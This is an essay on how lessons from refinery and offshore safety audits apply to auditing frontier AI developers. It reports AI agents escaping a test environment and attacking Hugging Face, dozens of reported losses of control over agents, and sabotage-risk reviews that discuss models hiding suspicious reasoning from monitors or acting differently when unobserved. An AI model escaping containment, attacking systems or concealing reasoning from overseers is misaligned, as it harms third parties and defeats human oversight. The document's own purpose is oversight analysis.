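# What Audits in Hazardous Industries Imply for Auditing Frontier AI Developers

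## Auditing how an AI company governs risk

An audit is an examination of an organisation, or part of its work, by people who did not do that work and who report what they find. For decades, auditors or inspectors have examined how refineries, offshore platforms, aircraft makers, nuclear plants and banks handle risk, and some of the worst failures in those industries happened at organisations whose audits looked good.

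Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google), are only now starting to hire auditors of this sort. On 29 September 2026, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, it has four layers: the company's own controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that oversees both sets of reports. The signatories have since agreed to hire the outside auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord sets no detailed standards for what that auditor must test, so the design of these audits is still undecided. Older industries have tried many designs, some of which worked badly.

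### Four ways to look at one safeguard

A developer might run a filter to stop its model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. A model tester sends the model dangerous questions and counts how many get through. A compliance auditor checks that the company has done what its own rules require, such as putting a filter on every product, testing before each release, and getting a signature. A governance auditor examines how the company makes decisions about the risk and controls it, including who decided how strict the filter should be, who would notice if it stopped running, whether that person could halt the service, and whether anyone ever has. A government inspector might do any of these jobs, but has legal powers, and the company cannot turn the inspector away.

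Model tests are by far the most developed of the four. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes how evaluators usually give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. The developer then publishes some of the results in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from such results about settings outside the test. Evaluators may also have little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates the biological capabilities of models, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model and got four, while a voluntary standard among evaluators treats 20 as often necessary. More days would have improved the test, but SecureBio still would not have learned from it what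 OpenAI meant to do with a bad result.

Compliance audits examine part of how a company governs risk. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, an outside party reviews the company about once a year, focusing on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Compliance findings can differ greatly in importance. In an October 2024 self-review, which Anthropic (2026) keeps on its policy page, the company reported that one round of evaluations had finished three days late and that some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step. The delay hardly matters, whereas the missing techniques could make a dangerous model look safe, though Anthropic judged that risk to be low. A checklist would count each as one missed requirement. Anthropic responded to the late evaluations by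 lengthening the interval between rounds from three months to six, arguing that rushing lowers quality. That may be right, but it means a company can restore compliance by changing the rule.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for the broader kind of audit. It distinguishes verification, which checks whether a particular claim by the company is true, from evaluation, which judges the company's systems and practices. The authors want auditors to do both across the whole company, with deep access to non-public information. They worry that an auditor who examines one component in isolation will draw a false conclusion about the rest. A model can pass every test and still do harm because the company contains it badly or because managers overrule their safety staff.

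A company can also have its own staff audit how it governs risk. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposes a team that reports directly to the board and is independent of senior management. He concedes that managers can capture such a team, and that it helps only if its members can recognise ineffective practices. By December 2025 there were few examples of either kind of audit. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), assurance at frontier developers "remains largely confined to narrow technical domains".

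### What there is to audit at a developer

An audit would naturally start with the developer's safety framework, the published document that lists the dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. These frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic has one for models that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. For a model that reaches Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

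Much depends on who decides whether a model has reached a capability threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached its threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". An auditor may be no better placed to make that judgement, but can find out who made it, on what evidence, and whether anybody disagreed. The company can also rewrite the standard it is audited against. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's framework committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry, and the company says it cannot commit to those recommendations unilaterally.

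System cards accompany individual models. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which covers its public models and the riskier internal ones and includes an overall judgement of the danger. The sabotage chapter of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from February, is organised as numbered claims, so an auditor can check each one against its evidence. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) released a similar argument, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, together with an independent review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

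The documents reflect decisions about whether to train a model, use it inside the company, and release it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report and decide what to do in response. The board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, learn of the decision afterwards. Both bodies must approve it only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers pose much the same risk anyway. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards. An auditor would want to see cases where the company chose caution. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports one at OpenAI, which in August 2026 paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold.

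Those pauses followed trouble with internal use, the part of the business that outsiders see least. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI attributed the attack to a combination of its models, including one it had not released, all with a reduced tendency to refuse hacking tasks. The attack did not involve a release decision, so an audit confined to releases would have missed it. For the same reason, an audit should also cover security, which includes preventing theft of the models as well as containing them, and the handling of incidents, including who hears of them, how soon, and what changes afterwards.

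Outsiders can struggle to establish even simple facts about how an AI company governs risk. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and OpenAI denied it (The Next Web, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). An auditor with staff lists and a few interviews could probably settle the matter in a day.

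### Detection, reporting, correction

An audit prevents harm only if the auditor sees the weakness (detection) and tells someone who can act on it (reporting), and the company fixes it (correction). Suppose a developer's rules require a person to review every alarm from the software that monitors its internal agents, but nobody reviews alarms at weekends. Each of the three steps could fail in this case.

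Suppose an AI company's weekend monitoring alarms go unreviewed until Monday. If the auditor samples alarms only from a Tuesday and a Wednesday, she finds a reviewer's initials on every one and passes the company, so the audit fails to detect the problem. If she samples a Sunday, she finds the problem, but the reporting can still fail. Her draft goes to the manager of the monitoring team, the final text mentions "scope to strengthen coverage", and the board reads a one-page summary with a green mark on it. Even if the report is blunt and the board accepts the finding, the problem may not be fixed. The manager writes a weekend rota, and the auditor closes the finding when the rota arrives. But a release is near, the people on the rota are busy with the release, and the alarms still wait until Monday. This last audit looks the best of the three on paper because its records show a finding that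 was reported, accepted and closed.

Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that its filters against help with biological weapons had not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* puts the number of chats at about 133 million. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, as rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal blog, points out. Once Anthropic knew, it published the fact, which many companies avoid doing. A competent compliance auditor could have caught the problem by listing every stream of traffic and checking whether the filter was on. An audit of governance would also ask why no one at the company did this for eleven months.

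### No catastrophe on record

Three differences make it doubtful that lessons from refineries or aircraft carry over to AI developers. No developer has yet caused a catastrophe to learn from, many of the hazards are new, and models and rules change month by month (Anthropic put five versions of its framework into force between February and July 2026). The lack of a catastrophe needs closer examination because a clean record can seem like evidence of safety.

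Suppose five companies have each worked at the frontier for four years, which makes 20 company-years without a catastrophe. If every company-year carries the same probability *p* of catastrophe, independently of the others, the chance of seeing none in 20 is (1 − *p*)^20. The conventional 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5%, which is about 14%. The rule of three approximates this limit as roughly 3/*n* after *n* trials with no event, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Here it gives 3/20, or 15% per company per year.

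This is an upper bound, and the true figure may be far lower. A record of 20 clean company-years is only a little over twice as likely at a yearly risk of 1% (82%) as at 5% (36%), so it does little to distinguish between them. Lowering the upper bound to 1% would take 300 clean company-years, or sixty years for five companies. The record also couldn't show whether auditing works. If audits cut the yearly risk from 2% to 1%, which would be a superb result, the expected number of catastrophes over 20 company-years would fall from 0.4 to 0.2, and the most likely number would be zero in both cases.

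Even the 15% ceiling is too low, because the rule assumes a constant risk. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the company's Critical threshold for cyberattack. A clean year with a much weaker model is poor evidence about a year with Astra. If only the latest year counts, *n* drops to 5 and the ceiling rises to 45% (the shortcut, which needs a larger *n*, gives 60%). The companies are also not independent of one another, since they build similar systems by similar methods. A flaw common to all of them would make the 20 company-years equivalent to fewer independent observations.

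### What can stand in for a track record

Auditors therefore need to measure events that happen more often than catastrophes, starting with near misses. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the company admitted to losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly. The allegations have not yet been tested in court, and OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

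A bare count of 80 escapes omits how many test runs there were and how severe each escape was. It also rises when monitoring improves, so a careful company can look worse than a careless one. If 80 escapes have led to no catastrophe, the rule of three puts the chance that any one escape ends in catastrophe below 3/80, or about 4%. Over 80 escapes, that gives a ceiling of three expected catastrophes, the same as 15% a year over 20 company-years, so the count doesn't tighten the bound. The useful extra information is how close each escape came to catastrophe, meaning which safeguards failed and which one held. According to the complaint, the attack in the Hugging Face case lasted roughly two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned from the victim that it had lost control. Auditors would need the incident files to judge the other escapes, and California says OpenAI has refused to provide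 detailed information about them.

Tests of safeguards produce numbers faster, in days instead of decades. An auditor who tries 300 times to get past a filter and fails every time can put a ceiling of about 1% on the success rate for attempts of that kind. That ceiling doesn't cover the other kinds of attempt that real attackers will make. When a safeguard has to contain the model itself, the model's behaviour under test may also be misleading. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, quoted by NPR, has warned that developers are losing the ability to evaluate how models behave when they believe nobody is watching.

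A third measure is how long a company takes to close an auditor's findings, which is available from the first audit onwards. It tracks correction directly, provided that the auditor checks the fix itself and does not accept a rota as proof. A company can still close many trivial findings quickly and leave the hard one open, so the age of the most serious open finding is probably a better measure. Nobody can yet check whether any of these measures predicts an AI catastrophe, because there is no record of such catastrophes to compare them with, which is also why auditors need indirect measures.

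### How strong the evidence is

Most of what we know about audits and disasters comes from accident investigations. Investigators reconstruct one failure in great detail, often with the power to compel documents and testimony, and can show how an auditor missed a weakness or how a company buried the finding. Their investigations are strong evidence that such failures can happen, but they can't reliably show how often, because investigators seldom study plants that had equally bad audits and no accident. Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were at the time.

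Statistical studies cover many sites or audits and can give rates. But regulators send more inspectors to worse plants, so inspections and accidents can rise together even where inspection helps. Randomised experiments avoid this problem by assigning audit designs at random, so that the groups otherwise differ only by chance. Such experiments are rare, and a result from one industry may depend on how that industry works. They give the strongest evidence on whether an audit design caused an effect, followed by statistical studies and then accident investigations, although investigations are usually the best source on how a failure came about.

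The evidence on AI developers so far is mostly company disclosures, journalism and a plaintiff's claims, plus a few outside inquiries, such as the one after the Hugging Face attack that ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions. A company's admission against its own interest is decent evidence that an event happened, but it does not show which audit design would have prevented the event. Nearly all the evidence on that question comes from older industries. Each finding from those industries therefore needs separate judgements of how well the evidence supports it there and how much of it still applies to a company whose hazards are new and whose models change every month.

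## Refinery audits before the Texas City explosion

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. BP's auditors had been recording the refinery's weaknesses for years. *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the final report of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, found that they had already identified many of the deficiencies that led to the explosion. The case is therefore evidence about what happens after auditors find problems, as well as whether they can find them.

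### How the tower overflowed

Operators were restarting a 170-foot distillation tower after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into it for over three hours while the valve that should have let liquid out was shut. The level gauge showed the level falling as the tower filled, and a separate high-level alarm did not sound. Liquid spilled into a pipe at the top, forced open three relief valves and ran into a blowdown drum, a vessel meant to catch such releases. The drum was too small, and its stack opened to the air. Neither BP nor the previous owner, Amoco, had connected it to a flare, which would have burned the vapour off safely. The liquid shot out of the stack and evaporated into a cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. All of those killed were contractors working in or near temporary trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum.

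In over three quarters of the tower's startups during the five years before the explosion, the liquid rose above the range of the gauge, and in nearly half it stayed there for more than an hour. Operators did not report this, and managers did not check the data in the control computer. Federal inspectors had cited a similar drum at the refinery as unsafe in 1992, but they withdrew the citation in a settlement after Amoco argued that the design met industry standards.

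### What the auditors found, and what BP did

US rules require a compliance audit of process safety every three years. Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and chemical releases, as opposed to injuries such as falls and cuts. BP conducted these audits at Texas City in 2001 and 2004, using experienced staff from its other sites. The auditors had one week, so they sampled some parts of the refinery and skipped others, and they mostly examined management systems without verifying what workers did.

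In 2001, auditors found that 9% of the recommendations from the refinery's hazard studies were still open, some of them since 1993. They also found that staff at some units had made changes without the required safety review, and that operating procedures did not match practice. In 2004, auditors found that 20% of open safety actions were overdue and that staff were still making changes before they were approved. Neither audit's findings named the unit that later exploded.

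One audit finding from 2004 came close to identifying the hazard behind the explosion. The refinery had no sizing calculations for many of its relief valves, and had known this for about ten years. BP had never finished the required safety study of the relief system in the unit that exploded. A proper study might have shown that the drum could not hold the flow from an overfilled tower. But engineers had already dismissed overfilling as not credible because they expected the gauge and alarm to prevent it. The refinery then left the tower's level instruments off its list of critical equipment, and investigators found no maintenance record for the gauge in the five years before the accident. An auditor who read the hazard study and the maintenance list separately could have found both in order. Finding the contradiction required checking whether the refinery maintained the instruments that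 the study relied on, which is roughly what offshore inspectors have since tried to do.

BP also commissioned broader reviews, and these were blunter.

| Review | What it found | What BP did |
|---|---|---|
| Study ordered by the site director, 2002 | Serious concern about a major incident, after more than 80 hydrocarbon leaks in two years | Spent mainly on docks, tanks and utilities, and skipped the recommended study of the process units |
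| Company safety audit, September 2003 | Equipment in poor condition, overdue safety actions left alone | Started a compliance programme aimed largely at workers' behaviour |
| London's review of 35 audits across BP, March 2004 | Weak leadership in 28 business units, poor grasp of major hazards | Told managers to check rules on matters such as working at height |
| Survey by the Telos Group, a consultancy, late 2004 | Production and budget rewarded before safety, widespread fear of a catastrophe | Accepted the findings in January 2005, two months before the explosion |

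The 2003 audit disappointed the site leader because many of its findings had come up before. By 2004 the refinery was closing 79% of its process-safety actions on time, down from 95% in 2002 and below its target of 90%. The process-safety manager blamed the fall on a 2003 decision to drop the measure from the bonus formula. The site had closed only a third of the actions from incident investigations by the end of 2004. Its 2005 safety plan, dated eight days before the explosion, warned that the refinery would probably kill someone within 12 to 18 months.

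The audits found some of the refinery's problems but missed others. Reporting worked better than one might expect, since London executives saw the 2002 study and two senior refining executives heard the main Telos findings in February 2005. It was weaker at the very top, where safety reports to the group's executives and board omitted the refinery's three major accidents of 2004. The system failed at correcting the problems, because the people who had accepted the findings did not control the money needed to fix them. In late 2004 group managers asked for a 25% budget cut at the refinery. The site leader objected, citing the state of the plant, and won back less than half of the cut.

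### Why falling injury rates reassured managers

BP judged safety mainly by the recordable injury rate, the number of injuries per 100 full-time workers per year. A refinery with 2,000 workers and 30 such injuries in a year has a rate of 1.5. A campaign about handrails and seat belts that prevents ten of those injuries lowers the rate to 1.0. A corroding pipe doesn't affect the rate until it bursts and injures someone, so the rate can improve for years while the chance of an explosion grows.

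In July 2004 the Texas City refinery reported its best injury rate ever to BP's head of refining, but presented no plan for its worsening process safety. Executives later considered stepping in further, but BP's safety vice-president for refining told investigators that they held back because injury rates had improved. Six days before the explosion, the site leader told supervisors that safety performance so far in 2005 "may be the best ever".

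Managers' incentives made this worse. The Telos consultants observed that managers were judged on injuries during their own tenure, whereas the damage from postponed maintenance might occur under a successor. Texas City had five plant managers between 2001 and 2003.

BP had better numbers available. Leaks and other losses of containment rose from 399 to 607 a year between 2002 and 2004. Texas City accounted for over 90% of the money that BP's refineries lost to process-safety incidents in 2004, up to August. More diligent reporting can raise a leak count, but it doesn't easily explain a $30 million fire like the one there in March 2004. That same year, three BP engineers, including the Texas City process-safety manager, published an article urging companies to track indicators of major hazards. This is some support for using near misses and overdue findings as a stand-in for a track record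 at AI developers, although the evidence comes from one plant, examined after the explosion.

### The Baker Panel's judgement

At the safety board's urging, BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US Secretary of State. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, spent about a year reviewing all five of the company's American refineries. It measured BP against best practice instead of legal minimums, and it did not investigate the cause of the explosion.

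The panel mainly criticized BP's process-safety audits for concentrating on compliance, checking that the management systems required by law were in place. BP did not appear to use the audits to find out whether those systems were making its sites safe, or how a site compared with the best in the industry. The panel was also concerned about the auditors' qualifications, the scope of the audits, BP's reliance on its own staff as auditors and the limited review of audit findings. The same findings recurred in successive audits, which suggested to the panel that BP was fixing symptoms rather than causes. BP also combined performance data as it moved up the company, so formal reports no longer showed figures for individual refineries by the time they reached the refining and marketing division.

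The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that cost-cutting had impaired process safety at Texas City, while the Baker Panel did not find enough evidence to say whether BP had ever deliberately withheld funds from safety projects for budget reasons. These findings can both be true, because a general budget cut can leave maintenance underfunded without anyone refusing a particular safety request. *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* (Dittrick, 2007) reported that BP disagreed with parts of the board's report but did not elaborate.

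The panel's criticism of compliance audits is fair but can be overstated. BP's two compliance audits found late corrections, unreviewed changes and the missing relief-valve calculations. Better auditors might also have reported the history of overfilled startups, but a company that had left a relief-valve problem open for ten years probably would not have acted on that finding.

### Can an audit make things worse?

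Some researchers argue that safety work can do harm by making people confident without cause. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, use the term "probative blindness" for an activity that gives people more confidence in safety than its evidence about real problems warrants. The term applies when someone carried out an activity that they meant or believed to produce new information about safety, and the organisation's beliefs did not change as a result. The definition deliberately leaves out whether those beliefs were correct, since that usually becomes clear only in hindsight.

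Technicians at Texas City often tested the high-level alarm on the blowdown drum by pushing its float up with a rod, and the alarm passed if it sounded. But the float was defective and probably would not have risen properly in liquid, and lifting it by hand hid that defect. The record of successful tests was worse than no record because it gave managers a reason not to look for the problem.

The broader reviews at Texas City fit the theory less well. Consultants and auditors reported many unwelcome findings, and local managers believed much of what they heard. Rae and Alexander's method assumes that people acted reasonably on what they believed, which is doubtful at Texas City, at least for executives who had heard the warnings and still cut the budget. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins, whose work the accident investigators drew on, describes a more familiar pattern in which someone in the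 organisation knows of a failure, but the people who decide either never learn of it or do nothing. BP's investigation of the March 2004 fire had concluded that the refinery did not encourage people to report bad news.

*The Process Safety Audit* (Allford, 2014), written from the European Process Safety Centre, an industry body, collects the standard complaints about audits: paperwork produced for its own sake, scores that mean little, and auditors who lack independence or competence. It also reports a survey of the centre's member companies, which thought outside audits achieve little in the long run unless the site also assesses itself continuously. The companies named timely follow-up of audit actions as the most troublesome area, and some had started unannounced or short-notice audits. The practitioners Allford cites conclude that companies should redesign audits or combine them with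 other tools rather than abandon them.

This is a reasonable reply, and Texas City partly supports it. But the respondents were all large multinationals describing their own systems, and Allford, in a short conference abstract, does not say how many there were. The survey is therefore evidence of what the industry believes, not of what works. Experiments in other settings provide better evidence that inspections can reduce harm.

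The critics' evidence has a similar weakness. Rae and Alexander chose four major accidents because existing accounts already treated beliefs about safety as an important factor. That is a sensible way to describe a phenomenon, but accidents picked after the event can't show how common it is. The Baker Panel allows a weak comparison, because it found material process-safety deficiencies at all five of BP's American refineries and the disaster happened at only one of them. This suggests that when audits and follow-up are bad, chance plays a large part in whether a disaster occurs.

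Some hazards also escape an audit because the company misjudges them. Rae and Alexander mention the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, after which the British regulator criticised the operators for not understanding how damaging a vapour cloud explosion could be. An auditor who works from the company's own list of hazards will tend to miss or misjudge the same ones. This matters more for AI developers than for refineries. Engineers knew in 2005 that towers overfill and that vapour clouds explode, so an outside specialist could have told BP, but there may be no such specialist for a new kind of AI model.

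### Would a review of an AI company repeat the mistake?

The nearest AI equivalent of BP's three-yearly audit is an outside review of whether a developer follows its own safety framework. Aidan Homewood and colleagues proposed such third-party reviews in 2025, and Anthropic already provides for one about once a year, covering procedure but not outcomes. The Baker Panel criticised nearly the same limit at BP. A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic ran its evaluations on schedule, that the right people signed the Risk Report and that a monitoring system exists, without learning whether the monitoring catches anything.

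Such a review would still be worth having, because it is inexpensive and would catch skipped steps, as BP's audits did. The danger is that a board or a government might assume a developer is safe because it complied with its own framework. A refinery audit at least tests a company against a legal standard that it did not write.

In a 2025 report, Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that the models take on their own initiative and that help bring about a catastrophe. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, assesses whether that argument is sound. METR's staff read the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from earlier tests of the models' behaviour, and the internal evidence that Anthropic had used to decide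 that Opus 4 was below one of its capability thresholds. They also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions and asked it to confirm or deny each one, with a short explanation.

One of those answers turned out to be unreliable. Models of this kind write out their reasoning before they reply, and monitors read that reasoning for signs of bad intent. If training punishes a model for suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to leave such thoughts out of its written reasoning while still having them. Anthropic first answered that there had been negligible training pressure to do this. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A reviewer who only checked that every question had an answer would have accepted the first one. Nothing suggests that Anthropic was hiding anything, so the example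 shows that even a cooperative company can give a wrong answer.

Anthropic gave METR estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, which bears on how capable the model could be. METR considered these estimates material to its assessment but could not verify them directly. It also thought about testing Anthropic's monitors on its own collection of transcripts from misbehaving models, but dropped the idea after consulting Anthropic's researchers because the behaviours in the collection did not match those the monitors are designed to detect. METR therefore relied on Anthropic's evidence that the monitors work, much as a refinery auditor might rely on good records of alarm tests without putting liquid in the drum to see whether the alarm sounds. METR recommends testing the monitors on models deliberately built to misbehave or on incidents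 that people have already identified.

Interviews were the thinnest part of METR's review. METR wanted to question employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check whether their accounts matched. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat system and let METR contact them and other staff privately, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time of publication. That employee's account showed no substantial inconsistencies. If one relevant employee in ten knew that an answer was wrong, one interview with a randomly chosen employee would have a 10% chance of reaching such a person, and ten interviews would have a 65% chance of reaching at least one (1 − 0.9^10). Volunteers are also not a random sample. By comparison, the Telos consultants at Texas City interviewed 112 people and surveyed 1,080.

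METR agreed that the risk was very low but objected to several steps in the argument. Its main objection was that Opus 4 could in theory do a good deal of misaligned reasoning by "instinct", without writing it down, and that Anthropic's tests would not make this obvious. It also urged Anthropic to put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents, so that a claim of having found nothing worrying would be stronger evidence. The Texas City refinery's incident databases were missing three of the eight earlier releases from the blowdown system, which shows why such documentation matters.

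A review like METR's would avoid the central error of BP's compliance audits, because the reviewers check whether the company's safety case is true. They still depend on what the company chooses to write down, though METR has since gone further by working inside Anthropic. Such a review also doesn't determine what happens to the findings. Anthropic responded to criticism as drafts went back and forth, and METR's count of significant issues fell from six to three. But METR's recommendations for future reports have no deadlines. Both models were already on the market when the review began, and Anthropic had released two newer ones before it was published.

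Both kinds of review could adopt an inexpensive precaution suggested by Texas City. Reviewers could begin with the previous reviewer's findings and tell the board which were still open and who had the budget to close them. BP's records already held most of that information. Its directors might not have acted on it in March 2005, but they would almost certainly have recognized it as bad news.

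## Offshore barrier inspections that follow one safeguard in depth

Much of the safety equipment on an offshore oil platform sits idle until an accident starts, so it can corrode for years without anyone noticing. North Sea regulators have therefore sent inspectors to examine individual safeguards closely, sometimes by asking the crew to activate one. BP's compliance auditors at Texas City rarely did this, and a gauge and alarm that everyone relied on did not work.

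### How a bow-tie works

A bow-tie diagram shows how one hazardous event could happen and what it could lead to. For a large gas leak on a platform, the analyst writes the leak in the middle of the page and lists possible causes on the left, such as corrosion, a dropped load or a joint that a maintenance crew left loose. The analyst draws a line from each cause to the leak and marks on it the barriers that should keep that cause from producing a leak. The possible consequences go on the right, such as a fire, an explosion or smoke reaching the crew. The lines to them cross the barriers that limit the harm, such as gas detectors, water sprays and a refuge. The lines meet at the leak and spread out again, which gives the diagram its bow-tie shape.

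Barriers can include people. *Principles for barrier management in the petroleum industry* (2017), from Norway's offshore regulator, the Petroleum Safety Authority (PSA), asks companies to work out "who does what with which equipment" when something goes wrong. PSA doesn't count a written procedure as a barrier, because a procedure only helps someone operate one. By the same rule, an AI developer's safety framework would not be a barrier, but the filters and staff that carry it out could be.

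*Predicting major hazard accidents in the process industry based on organizational factors* (Schmitz, Reniers and colleagues, 2021) describes a barrier as a set of elements that detect, decide or act. When gas leaks, a sensor has to detect it, a control system or an operator has to decide to shut a valve, and the valve has to close. The barrier fails if any one of these fails, so testing only the valve can't show that the barrier works.

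The safety consultant Peter Wilkinson recommends using bow-tie diagrams to choose which controls to check. His paper *The role of "Active Monitoring" in Preventing Major Accidents* distinguishes routine checks by managers from audits by independent people, and he thinks companies need both. He worries that if a company calls every check an audit, its managers will leave the checking to the auditors.

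### Following one barrier from the claim to the live test

An auditor can use the diagram to examine one safeguard in depth. She picks one catastrophic event and one barrier against it, then follows that barrier through the company's claim, the performance standard, the test records, the overdue maintenance and a live test, ending with the person who is allowed to bypass it. The dampers on a platform's refuge are a good example, because *Testing regime for offshore TR-HVAC fire dampers & TR pressurisation requirements* (2006), from Britain's offshore regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes them in unusual detail.

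The crew shelters in the refuge during a fire or gas leak, usually for about an hour. Fire dampers are shutters that close the refuge's air ducts to keep out flames, smoke and gas. Operators must submit a safety case, a document in which they argue that they control the major risks. In many safety cases, they claimed that the dampers would be available about 99% of the time.

The next step is the performance standard, which defines what counts as working. An international standard allows a damper two to four seconds to close after the signal. But HSE knew of several recent cases in which the gas or smoke detectors in the air intake took minutes to respond. A company that timed only the damper could meet the standard while gas was entering the refuge.

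Inspectors then check test records. HSE wanted full-loop tests, in which someone applies smoke or gas to a detector on the platform and checks that the dampers close. Some operators instead "forced" the signal from the control room, which skips the detector. The alarm test at Texas City, where technicians lifted the float with a rod, had the same flaw. HSE still thought forced tests were useful because they would reveal damper hinges that had seized up with corrosion, as many had.

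Supporting a claim of 99% reliability also takes about 300 tests in a row without a failure, by the rule of three. A damper tested weekly, as HSE recommended, would need almost six years to reach that number, and one tested monthly would need 25. An operator can reach it sooner by pooling results from similar dampers, but a 99% figure in a safety case is mostly an assumption if it rests on a few dozen tests.

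Overdue maintenance can be a misleading measure, though it seems the easiest thing to check. Schmitz and colleagues cite the point that a company with long inspection intervals may have no backlog and still run an unacceptable risk. For example, HSE thought that testing dampers every three months generally left the hinges too much time to corrode, yet an operator who kept to that schedule would have no overdue tests. The auditor should also check that the schedule includes dampers low on the structure, since these may need scaffolding to reach and could have been left off.

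Inspectors then watched live tests. Of 17 refuge ventilation systems tested in 2005 and 2006, eight had serious defects and five had minor ones, mostly because the dampers did not operate as designed. HSE does not explain how inspectors chose the 17, so the failure rate across the North Sea may have been lower. But a 99% success rate would imply about one failure across all 100 or so installations in the programme, so eight serious defects would be too many even if inspectors had picked the worst 17.

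The last step is to examine who can decide to keep operating without the barrier. Energy Voice, a trade news site, reported that in February 2024 the Fulmar A platform imported gas for just over two weeks although three sections of its deluge system, which sprays water on a fire, had failed their standard. The standard required fewer than 5% of the nozzles to be blocked by corrosion and marine growth. HSE issued an improvement notice, a legal order to correct a breach. Because the standard was clear and the operator had a figure to compare with it, an auditor would concentrate on who allowed the platform to keep running, what that person knew, and what extra protection the crew had in the meantime.

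### What Key Programme 3 found

HSE's damper tests were part of Key Programme 3 (KP3), which ran from 2004 to 2007. Low oil prices in the 1990s had led companies to cut maintenance, and equipment integrity failures had killed two people in 2002. Taf Powell, then head of HSE's Offshore Division, reports in *3-year study concludes industry needs stronger focus on asset integrity* (2008) that inspectors covered nearly 100 installations run by 33 companies.

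The programme combined live tests with a review of how each company managed maintenance. HSE's *Analysis of inspection reports from Asset Integrity Key Programme 3* describes teams of three, two of them technical specialists, who filled in standard templates and rated each topic red, amber or green. A central committee later reviewed the reports and gave each installation one overall rating per topic. This allowed comparisons between companies, which ordinary inspections do not.

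Offshore Technology reported that 58% of installations were red or amber for the physical state of the plant, and 16% of these were red. Powell judged that companies controlled the main pipework and primary structures reasonably well, but that valves and other secondary equipment were in decline. Mobile drilling rigs did better overall than fixed platforms but had worrying results on refuge ventilation, refuge doors and deluge systems. Investigators had identified all three as problems after the 1988 Piper Alpha explosion, which killed 167 people in the North Sea.

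KP3 also explained why managers had not noticed. Companies often applied the same vague standard to all their installations, with no pass mark, so staff on shore couldn't tell whether a barrier met it. Senior managers watched maintenance backlogs, which gave only a partial picture. Many companies had audits, but designed them to check compliance with procedures. Powell suggested that the rigs were in better shape partly because clients audit them extensively before and during hire. He also cited their simpler equipment and their resale value as reasons.

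Chris Allen of Oil & Gas UK, the trade association, argued that the installations were not unsafe, because HSE would otherwise have had a duty to shut them down. He has a point, since a seized damper harms nobody until there is smoke. But it leaves the crew with a refuge whose ducts are open, contrary to the safety case, and a regulator that waits for immediate danger will act too late on barriers of this kind. HSE did serve 18 improvement or prohibition notices over the condition of equipment between March 2005 and October 2007.

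After a parliamentary debate on the twentieth anniversary of Piper Alpha, the government asked HSE to check on progress. According to SHP's *Asset integrity remains a challenge for offshore industry* (2009), HSE found that companies had satisfactorily addressed every red rating. But HSE warned that new owners and new maintenance software could interrupt the flow of information to managers.

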